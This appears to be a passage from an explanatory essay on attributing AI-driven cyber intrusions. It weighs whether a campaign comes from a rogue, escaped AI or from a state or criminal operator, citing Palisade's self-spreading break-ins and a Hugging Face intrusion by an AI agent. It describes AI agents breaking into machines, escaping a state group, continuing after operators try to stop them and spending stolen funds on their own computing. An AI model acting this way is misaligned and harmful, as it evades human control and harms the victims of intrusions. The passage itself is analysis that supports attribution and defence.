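Activity without breaks would be weak evidence that an AI was acting without a state, because an unattended agent working for a government wouldn't take breaks either. A rogue AI could also leave many signs of human involvement. In Palisade's chain of break-ins, every copy received the original prompt, so someone who examined only the last machine would have found instructions written by a person and might reasonably have concluded that the person was still in charge. An AI that used ARTEX would be running a Chinese-made program, and one that had escaped from a state group might keep that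 group's servers, tools and list of targets. Investigators would probably blame the state, and its denial that it was giving the orders could be true and still not be believed.

The Hugging Face case shows how difficult it can be to tell whose AI agent is behind an intrusion, even when nobody is hiding. The company knew that the intruder was an AI agent, but OpenAI's records identified whose it was. If the agent used an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, no developer would have matching records.

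The best evidence would probably come from the agent's own files and from what happened to the things it stole. Long logs with no new human instructions would help, but an agent following standing instructions would leave those too. Stronger evidence would be that the agent kept going after its operator had been arrested or had tried to stop it, or that it spent what it stole on its own computing and nobody collected the rest. Investigators would need weeks or months of records to establish this. Until then, they would most likely attribute the campaign to an unknown criminal group that used AI.
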